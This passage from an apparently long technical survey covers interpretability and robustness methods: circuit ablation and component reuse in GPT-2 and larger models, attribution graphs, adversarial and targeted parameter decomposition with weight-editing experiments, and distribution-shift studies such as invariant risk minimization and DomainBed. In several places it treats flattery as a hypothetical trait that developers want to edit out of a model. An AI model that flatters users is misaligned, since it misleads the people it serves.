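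The dose also shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, with a neutral value of 4. Zero is even lower than the value for "false", so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model toward "false" on both statements. On the true statement the dose is −2, which means the signal is reversed and twice its normal strength.

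In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not fit the line. What looked like a backup becoming active may therefore be partly counterweights opposing the main part less once it is removed. If so, developers could look for counterweights before making an edit. In each of the four larger models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the main neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes, but the evidence on those models covers only one-word true-or-false answers. Whichever explanation is right, removing only the main part leaves much of the behavior in place.

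### Parts that several tasks share

If every task had its own circuit, a developer could remove one circuit without affecting the other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. One was the name task, and the other listed three colored objects and asked for the color of one. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

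In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In the color task, three heads pass on which object the question is about, and the inhibition heads do nothing useful. The model always chose one of the three listed colors but was right only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the three inhibition heads and on one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, making all four attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes, but this isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing which colors are wrong. The result supports the claim that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, because the copying heads reacted as they do in the name task. Ablating those copying heads to change how the model handles names would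 probably also affect how it handles colors.

Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to need similar steps. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether unrelated tasks share parts too. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and school science questions. For each prompt, they used gradients to approximate patching and selected the most important 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. The table shows the results from one of their two selection methods.

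| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Addition was an exception, since removing only the parts that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

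Removing a whole MLP block is a crude edit, so the damage to other tasks is weak evidence that the tasks are entangled. The neuron results suggest that smaller units separate the tasks better. But a task's neuron circuit contains only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on any one prompt, so an edit to it may miss much of what the model uses. For the name task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also note that their findings apply less directly to edits that change directions in the activations.

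*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more optimistic view, based on how much the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task overlap with those most important for another in six models. But overlap is only indirect evidence about the effects of edits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a circuit found for one task may support another even when the two circuits share few connections. It therefore also tests how well a model does one task when only the other task's circuit receives the normal input.

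### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Some skills may have no single mechanism to remove. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. Most of their results are for Llama3-8B, whose arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Within the model's later MLP blocks, about 1.5% of the neurons were enough for high faithfulness.

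Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others were active when the numbers fit a pattern, such as the first number being even. The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to simple rules like these, which they call *heuristics*. Each rule slightly raises the logits of many possible answers, and the model picks an answer such as 158 because many rules raise its logit at once.

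Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The remaining rules were often enough to produce the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a prompt did much more damage than removing the same number from rules that did not apply.

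Removing one rule from a skill like this has limited side effects but leaves most of the skill intact. The same would be true of flattery if it consisted of many separate habits.

The rules are also only partly specific to each operation. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were important only for that operation, and the rest were important for at least one other. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, and the neurons might have a simpler description that they did not consider. They also caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

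### Attribution graphs and features shared across languages

Heads are too coarse to separate many tasks, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore began tracing circuits made of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a *transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks instead of dividing up the blocks' weights. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active on each token.

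For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph* with the active features as points and their effects on one another as arrows, then remove the points and arrows that matter least. For example, an 18-layer test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and from those features to the answer.

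The graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may reach the same answer in a different way. When the transcoder replaced the test model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For each graph, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms match. To check the mechanisms, they changed features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

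The graphs also take each head's attention pattern as given, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, and a graph of this kind would leave out that step.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. According to Willison's (2025) summary, the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found very similar features across languages, which later layers turned into words of a particular language.

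Such sharing could let a developer change a function everywhere it occurs with one edit. If a model represents flattery with the same features in English and French, an edit tested only in English may also work in French. By contrast, in the small network that learned addition twice, editing one adder left the other unchanged. But editing a shared part causes side effects when that part also serves a function the developer wants to keep.

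### Why one set of prompts is not enough

A circuit that works on a set of prompts may not be the only one the model uses on those prompts. If either of two circuits can produce the answer, each will have perfect faithfulness on its own. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. When they removed random heads or one whole group, the circuit and the model behaved similarly. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the original 3.56. The model could therefore use more than the 26 heads in their circuit.

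Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues found that the model reused the name circuit on variants of the prompt but added input connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the most important 5% of connections for different variants of the same task. The overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) averaged between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the model and task.

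Some of these circuits worked poorly on other variants. In a task that required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to track which items go together, a circuit found on one variant had a faithfulness of only 39% on another, where that variant's own circuit reached 93%. An edit based on the first circuit could therefore look complete on the prompts used to find that circuit but leave much of the behavior in place on others.

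The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of heads and blocks, and the two circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 0.23. When they used only the first method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Some of the apparent sharing between tasks may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

Faithfulness scores don't always identify the better circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of tools for finding and testing circuits, uses several measures because changing the type of ablation can change which search method appears best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size, made by altering reference circuits with known mechanisms. Some altered circuits had higher faithfulness than the reference but reproduced much less of the model's behavior on new prompts, even when both tests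 used the same type of ablation. A developer who used faithfulness scores to choose which circuit to edit could therefore pick the worse one.

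## Splitting the weights into components

A developer who wants to change a model permanently has to change its weights. Circuits made of transcoder features are a poor guide to those changes, because a transcoder only imitates the model's MLP blocks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such a substitute has a different form from the original and can carry out computations that the original could not. An edit designed on the transcoder therefore has no exact counterpart in the model's weights.

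*Parameter decomposition* instead splits the network's weights into a sum of *parameter components*, each meant to capture one mechanism. Adding up any selection of components gives a possible setting of the weights, so a researcher can test a supposed mechanism by removing its component and running the network. The method also works on attention layers, which have been hard to break up by studying activations.

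### Parts that read one direction and write another

A weight matrix W turns a layer's input into its output. Its simplest piece is a *rank-one part*, which has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. The part multiplies the input by v, number by number, adds up the results to get a reading, and then adds that multiple of u to the output. The whole matrix is a sum of such parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

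Suppose part 1 reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 2), while part 2 reads (1, −1) and writes (3, 1). Their sum is the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).

| Input | Reading of part 1 | Reading of part 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | (4, 8) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | (6, 2) |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | (10, 10) |

The input (2, 2) is orthogonal (at right angles) to part 2's reading direction, so the reading is zero and deleting part 2 does not change the output. On the input (3, 1), deleting part 2 changes the output from (10, 10) to (4, 8).

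The same matrix can also be split by output neuron. One part reads (4, −2) and writes only to the first neuron, and the other reads (3, 1) and writes only to the second. These parts also add up to W, but all three inputs require both. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split. Parameter decomposition favors the one that uses fewer parts on a typical input. It can also use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can be used to look for mechanisms that share dimensions in superposition.

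### Four requirements

First, the parts must add up to the original weights. In the 2026 version of the method, a remainder covers whatever the parts miss, and training keeps that remainder small.

The second is that the model should need few parts on any one input. A separate network takes the model's activations as input and predicts an importance g for every part on every token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). Training penalizes high values of g.

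The third requirement is the strictest. Researchers must be able to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. During training, the share of each part that stays in the model is

share kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while r alone decides the fate of a part with an importance of 0. Suppose that two parts push an answer's logit up by 5 and down by 5. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, but removing either one doesn't, so the method must count both as needed.

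Without the third requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training text. Each component would produce the right output for its text, with all the others marked as unneeded. Every output would be correct as long as the others were all switched off together, but the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The requirement rules this out because leaving some of the others switched on would ruin the output.

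Finally, each part should be simple. Being rank-one helps, but one such part can still serve two unrelated functions that never occur together. The 2026 version therefore adds a penalty for each part that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens that need it:

penalty = n × log₂(1 + n)

The training penalty is about 4,480 for a part needed on 500 tokens, but about 3,990 in total for two parts needed on 250 tokens each. Training therefore favors splitting a part in two if its functions occur on different tokens. Some mechanisms need several rank-one parts, possibly in different layers, and a later step can group these parts into one component.

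### From attributions to an adversary

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, kept a fixed number of the top-ranked components, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with this method. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The researcher had to choose in advance how many components to keep for each input, and the method found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. Gradient estimates of importance are often wrong.

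Their stochastic version replaced the full-sized components with rank-one parts. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, this reduces the size of a part from about 2.4 million numbers to 3,840. It also replaced the gradient estimates with the predicted importance g, and tested the predictions by removing random shares of the unneeded parts. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some on which the first version had failed.

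In one type of toy network, which compresses several inputs into fewer dimensions, the method finds one part of the weights for each input. Deleting such a part disturbs other features less than removing a direction from the activations. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, removing the first feature's direction lowered the second's reading from 1 to 0.75. Deleting the part that writes the first feature would leave that reading at 1. This works because the three features are still separate in the input to those weights. A part that reads from a layer where features already overlap may respond to other features too.

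Random removals test the average case, so they can miss the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random removals only, they could find combinations that made the model's predictions worse than chance. In 2026 they therefore added an adversary to the training, a method called *adversarial parameter decomposition*. The adversary adjusts r by gradient steps to do as much damage as possible, and training changes the parts and their importances to make that damage small.

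An unlimited adversary would be too strict. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each add noise to the output, half +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, but an adversary that removes only the negative half leaves a total of +0.5. To prevent this, the researchers look for removals that do damage across many texts, rather than ones tuned to the noise in a single text.

### A four-layer language model in 10,000 parts

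Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They gave the method 38,912 parts for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and it used 9,972 of them. Each token needed 205 of those on average, or about 2%.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of the parts remain. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

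| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts and random shares of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. Some of the model's finer abilities must therefore depend on parts that the method counts as unneeded, or on the remainder.

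The gap is larger when an adversary chooses which parts to remove. The researchers measured the divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Even a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability could not exceed 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts ruins the model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the any-combination requirement as only partly satisfied.

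The decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in their usual way with the same number of active parts, but the two methods had been trained toward different goals. When Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the transcoders on the model's final output, the best ones did better than the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 0.2 when tested on those activations, but by about 3 when each one's input included the errors of those before it. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 under either condition. The transcoders had apparently adapted to a particular setup, which makes them a less reliable guide to the original mechanisms.

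A small circuit can be enough to produce a model's output and still leave out many parts that affect it. For example, the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this to 0.90 when everything else is removed. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. Csordás and colleagues also didn't use an adversary when training the masks they used to find modules, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that such masks capture everything the network uses.

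### Attention functions spread over several heads

Most circuit studies treat an attention head as one unit. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a *query* from the current token matches a *key* from the earlier one. Separate matrices produce the queries and keys. In the decomposed model, the parts of these matrices usually extend across several heads.

One head in the second layer attends mainly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". But a single query part and a single key part, both active on nearly every token, produce attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, this attention fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it strongly. Removing other query parts made almost no difference. A developer who deleted only the previous token head would therefore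 leave other heads in the layer performing the same function.

But the query part also has a second function. It combines with another key part, which responds mostly to punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Removing the query part would disrupt both functions. Removing the punctuation key part should mainly affect the second, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not report that test. Splitting up the weights can therefore show that two functions share a part, and where an editor might still change one separately.

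### Editing emoticons by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the parts are useful for editing by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Colons have many other uses, so they couldn't change what follows every colon. They found six parts in the third layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They kept the reading direction of one of these parts and replaced its writing direction with the one that promotes the token "o".

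The edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon. The researchers measured its side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other text where the part was unneeded. For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, to train small additions to the same matrix. This training rewarded "o" in the right places and penalized changes to the surrounding tokens.

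With ten training examples, LoRA had milder side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons, but worse ones in other text. With 947 examples, its side effects were milder in both places. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to handle nothing else. The hand edit, however, needs no training examples of the new behavior. That could matter for a trait such as flattery, where examples that cover every situation are hard to collect, but only if the trait has parts as specific as the ones for emoticons.

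### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and a developer may care about only one behavior. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, therefore split only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of texts into small components. The rest of each weight matrix goes into one large catch-all component. On the chosen texts, an adversary may remove the catch-all, so the small components have to reproduce the model's behavior without it. On ordinary text the catch-all stays in place, and training penalizes any small component that the model needs there.

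They first applied this to CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. The decomposition took about 7% of the computing needed for the full one and found 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS, which is fairly close, and by 2 or more on every other language tested. Many of the 1,638 parts are also used on other text, so removing them all would affect more than CSS. They therefore picked out parts that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left those on other languages unchanged.

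A second experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The model had memorized the endings of two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found some parts that mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Removing the parts specific to one ending erased that ending but not the other, which is a double dissociation. The divergence on more than 100,000 tokens of general text stayed below 0.01.

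They also ran the decomposition without ordinary text or a catch-all. The resulting parts reproduced the two endings correctly, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's output on other text. Many different parts can give the right output on such a narrow set of inputs, and the training did not constrain what those parts do to other text.

Targeted decomposition can miss mechanisms when a network has backups. If two mechanisms can each produce an answer, the pressure to use few parts favors keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that copies a number in two separate ways, and the decomposition missed many of the parts involved. They found no sign of this problem in the "np" and "pd" experiment, but some evidence of it for CSS. They note that full decomposition hasn't solved it either.

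### Does finding parts show that the network has them?

Parameter decomposition searches for sparse, removable parts, so finding some doesn't show that the network consists of them. The method assumes that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, as Bushnaq and colleagues say. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the broader objection that a researcher who chooses the units of analysis also defines what counts as a mechanism, and that controlling a model's behavior through those units doesn't establish that they match its internal circuit.

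One reply is that the search for components can fail, and sometimes does. In toy networks with known mechanisms, it could have returned the wrong ones. In the language model, the adversary could have broken the decomposition at once, but it succeeded only after a fairly long search. Nobody knows how much resistance is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that someone might realistically make. That standard is sensible for a planned edit on known kinds of text, but meeting it is weaker support for a claim about what the network is made of.

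If the parts belong to the network, repeated runs of the decomposition should also find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions.

| What the researchers compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Writing directions | 0.48 |
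| Reading directions | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Whole rank-one parts before training | 0.01 |
| Features of single-layer transcoders, trained in the usual way | 0.81 |

The runs agree far more than chance, but they don't converge on one set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, also vary between runs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of their features remain the same. The baseline in the table is an untrained decomposition of the trained model, so it doesn't show whether a network with random weights would split just as neatly. Lepori and colleagues' control tested this for masks.

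Targeted decomposition gave more consistent results. In the four-layer model, two runs on the "np" and "pd" prompts largely agreed, especially on the reading directions. Of the 77 parts found for both prompts together, 69 closely matched parts found for one prompt alone. But the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 parts on those prompts. Two parts that are always active together on the texts used can merge into one, so the number of mechanisms depends partly on which texts the researcher chooses.

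The number of available parts matters less. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied it from half to four times the original number, the decomposition still used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts. This count uses a slightly different method from the one that gave 9,972. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available, as broad features split into narrower ones.

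Edits whose results were predicted in advance give the most direct evidence. In the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the writing directions of parts specific to "np" and "pd" and kept their reading directions. The model then exchanged the two endings, as it should if the parts do what they appear to do. On most other text the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model would have written "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Nothing in the training had rewarded this outcome, and the researchers tried the swap on only two pairs of parts, so they did not pick one success from many attempts.

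Such edits are better evidence that behaviors can be changed separately than that the decomposition has found the network's own parts. The swap shows that these two endings can be changed separately on the text tested, even if another decomposition would be equally good. LoRA changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit and without identifying any mechanism, so a clean edit doesn't have to follow the network's own divisions.

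An outside test on larger models was much less favorable. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in each of three models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a part was active and one that belonged to another part, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature, measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature, and compared this with removing random parts. A ratio above 1 means the change was better confined than with random parts.

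| Model | Odd one found, adversarial method | Odd one found, Cao and colleagues' method | Edit ratio, adversarial method | Edit ratio, Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Their own method ties each part of the weights to a feature in the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's immediate output as well as the model's final output. This suggests that finding useful parts of the weights in larger models may require information from the activations. But the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and splitting one matrix is a different task from splitting a whole small model. Even their best edits were very imprecise. In Qwen-3-8B, the change in the chosen feature was only about 0.05 times the change in the others, by their measure.

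### The distance to frontier models

Full adversarial decomposition has so far worked on a model with 67 million parameters, and the targeted version on one similar in size to GPT-2 small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the limit of these demonstrations at about 100 million parameters. The Gemma 2 models, for which researchers have published large sets of activation features, are between ten and a thousand times bigger. Cao and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters but split only one of its matrices.

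One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts which parts the four-layer model needs has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model itself. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect frontier models to require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the results against. Targeted decomposition takes less computation, but the developer must first find texts that bring out the whole behavior. Two fixed phrases are enough for "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey expect even ordinary facts about the world to take more work, both in choosing the texts and in designing the edits.

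## Testing whether predictions survive a change in the data

Splitting up a network's weights takes more compute as models grow. Researchers can use less compute by changing the data, without altering the network, and checking which predictions still hold. A *distribution shift* is a change between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later given. Researchers who study such shifts often start from a theory of how they arise in the world.

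### One factor for each cause

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call this theory the *principle of independent causal mechanisms*. Take a set of variables X₁ to Xₙ in which no variable causes itself through a loop. If the unexplained influences on each variable are independent, the probability of any combination of values is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

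Each factor is the probability distribution of one variable given its direct causes, and corresponds to one mechanism in the world. Under the principle, changing one factor does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Philosophers dispute whether all causes can be separated in this way, but many ordinary ones can.

One such example is the effect of altitude on temperature at weather stations in two countries. The numbers here are invented.

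| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations at high altitude | 50% | 20% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| All stations that are cold | 55% | 34% |
| Cold stations that are high | 82% | 53% |
| Warm stations that are high | 11% | 3% |

The top three rows describe the data in causal order, from altitude to temperature, and the bottom three describe the same data in reverse. The countries differ only in where people built the stations. This difference changes one number in the causal description and every number in the reverse one. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that for any two variables where one causes the other, changing either factor of the causal description alters both factors of the reverse one, unless effects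 happen to cancel out.

Schölkopf and colleagues also propose the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, which is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few causal factors. This empirical claim can fail. For example, a medical model that moves to a new hospital may face different patients, scanners and record-keeping all at once.

Where the hypothesis holds, we can test whether a network mirrors the causal factors by checking whether a local change in the world requires only a local change in the network. Suppose one part of a network stores how common each altitude is, and another stores the effect of altitude on temperature. To adapt to the second country, training needs to change only the part for altitudes. If the parts instead stored how common each temperature is and how likely each altitude is at a given temperature, training would have to change both. A network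 that only predicts temperature from altitude should work in the second country without retraining, but one that predicts altitude from temperature should need it.

### Digits whose color misleads

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a widely used example of such a shift from pictures of handwritten digits:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as "low" and 5 to 9 as "high".
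2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time.
3. Color each digit red or green according to its label. The color matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second training set and 10% in the test set.

Only the link between color and label changes between the sets, while the link between shape and label stays the same. But color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time across the two training sets, so a network that minimizes its training error will rely on color more than shape.

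| Network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training pools the two training sets, which hides the fact that color is more reliable in one than in the other. *Invariant risk minimization* keeps them apart and looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in both. In its ideal form, it requires a single final classifier that is the best possible one for every training set. That is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They train the network Φ to minimize

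sum over training sets e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

- Φ is the network's output, a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other. A score further from zero means more confidence.
- Rₑ(Φ) is the network's error on training set e.
- w multiplies every score, making all predictions more or less confident. The slope shows whether a small change in confidence would reduce the error on that set. It is zero if the confidence is already right.
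- λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with the error.

Two simple networks, one that uses only color and one that uses only shape, show the effect of the penalty. The usual error measure is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a clue that is right with probability p, a score of size ln(p/(1 − p)) minimizes the average error. A network that treats color as 85% reliable gives scores of size 1.73. The ideal size is 1.39 in the first training set and 2.20 in the second, so the network is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and it is penalized for both. The ideal size for shape is 1.10 in both sets, so a network that uses shape gets no penalty.

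But the penalty on color is small. The squared slopes add up to 0.015, while relying on shape raises the total error by 0.28. The network that uses shape therefore has the lower penalized loss only if λ is above about 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that their approach works for linear models given enough varied training sets, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear models. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Only two predictors meet the ideal requirement no matter how reliable the color is. One uses shape alone, and the other always outputs zero. The error term rules out the zero predictor.

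### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Researchers later proposed many methods for *domain generalization*, which means training on data from several sources, or domains, to predict well on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments had exaggerated the benefits of these methods. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built a common test called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. They compared ordinary training with eight of these methods, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each and three ways of choosing among those settings.

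No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table shows the results for invariant risk minimization (IRM). The colored-digit figures are averages over three tests, each using a different color set as the new domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, colored digits | IRM, colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
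| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the colored digits, invariant risk minimization had a large advantage only when the researchers could use the test domain to choose its settings. Choosing settings with held-out images from the training domains favors networks that use color, because color helps predict the label there. A developer who doesn't know how a model's future inputs will differ from its training data has the same problem. The method may be able to find the right feature, but the developer has no data that shows which settings to use.

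The averages also don't show how badly networks fail when the colors reverse. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports separate experiments in which ordinary training scored 21.1% on the reversed colors, invariant risk minimization 21.5%, and the paper's new method 59.9%.

DomainBed is a weak test of whether networks separate causes from shortcuts. In six of its seven datasets, all except the colored digits, a new domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether these were the right datasets, and they credited the strong results of ordinary training to larger networks, varied training images and careful tuning.

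Later papers disagree about whether newer methods beat ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of ordinary training a "persistent puzzle" and quotes a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) instead credits two newer methods with the best results. One of them, SWAD, looks for a region of weights where the error stays low and does not try to find causes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the DomainBed result as a reason for running a similar comparison on models that combine several kinds of input.

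Such results are harder to interpret for large pretrained models, because their training data may already include the supposedly new domain. According to *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that these models' apparent success on such tests is often an "illusion" caused by this overlap.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails when the data changes may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. Even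 a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94% on gray, compared with 38.4% on ordinary pictures.

These networks could recognize the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the other layers and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
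|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
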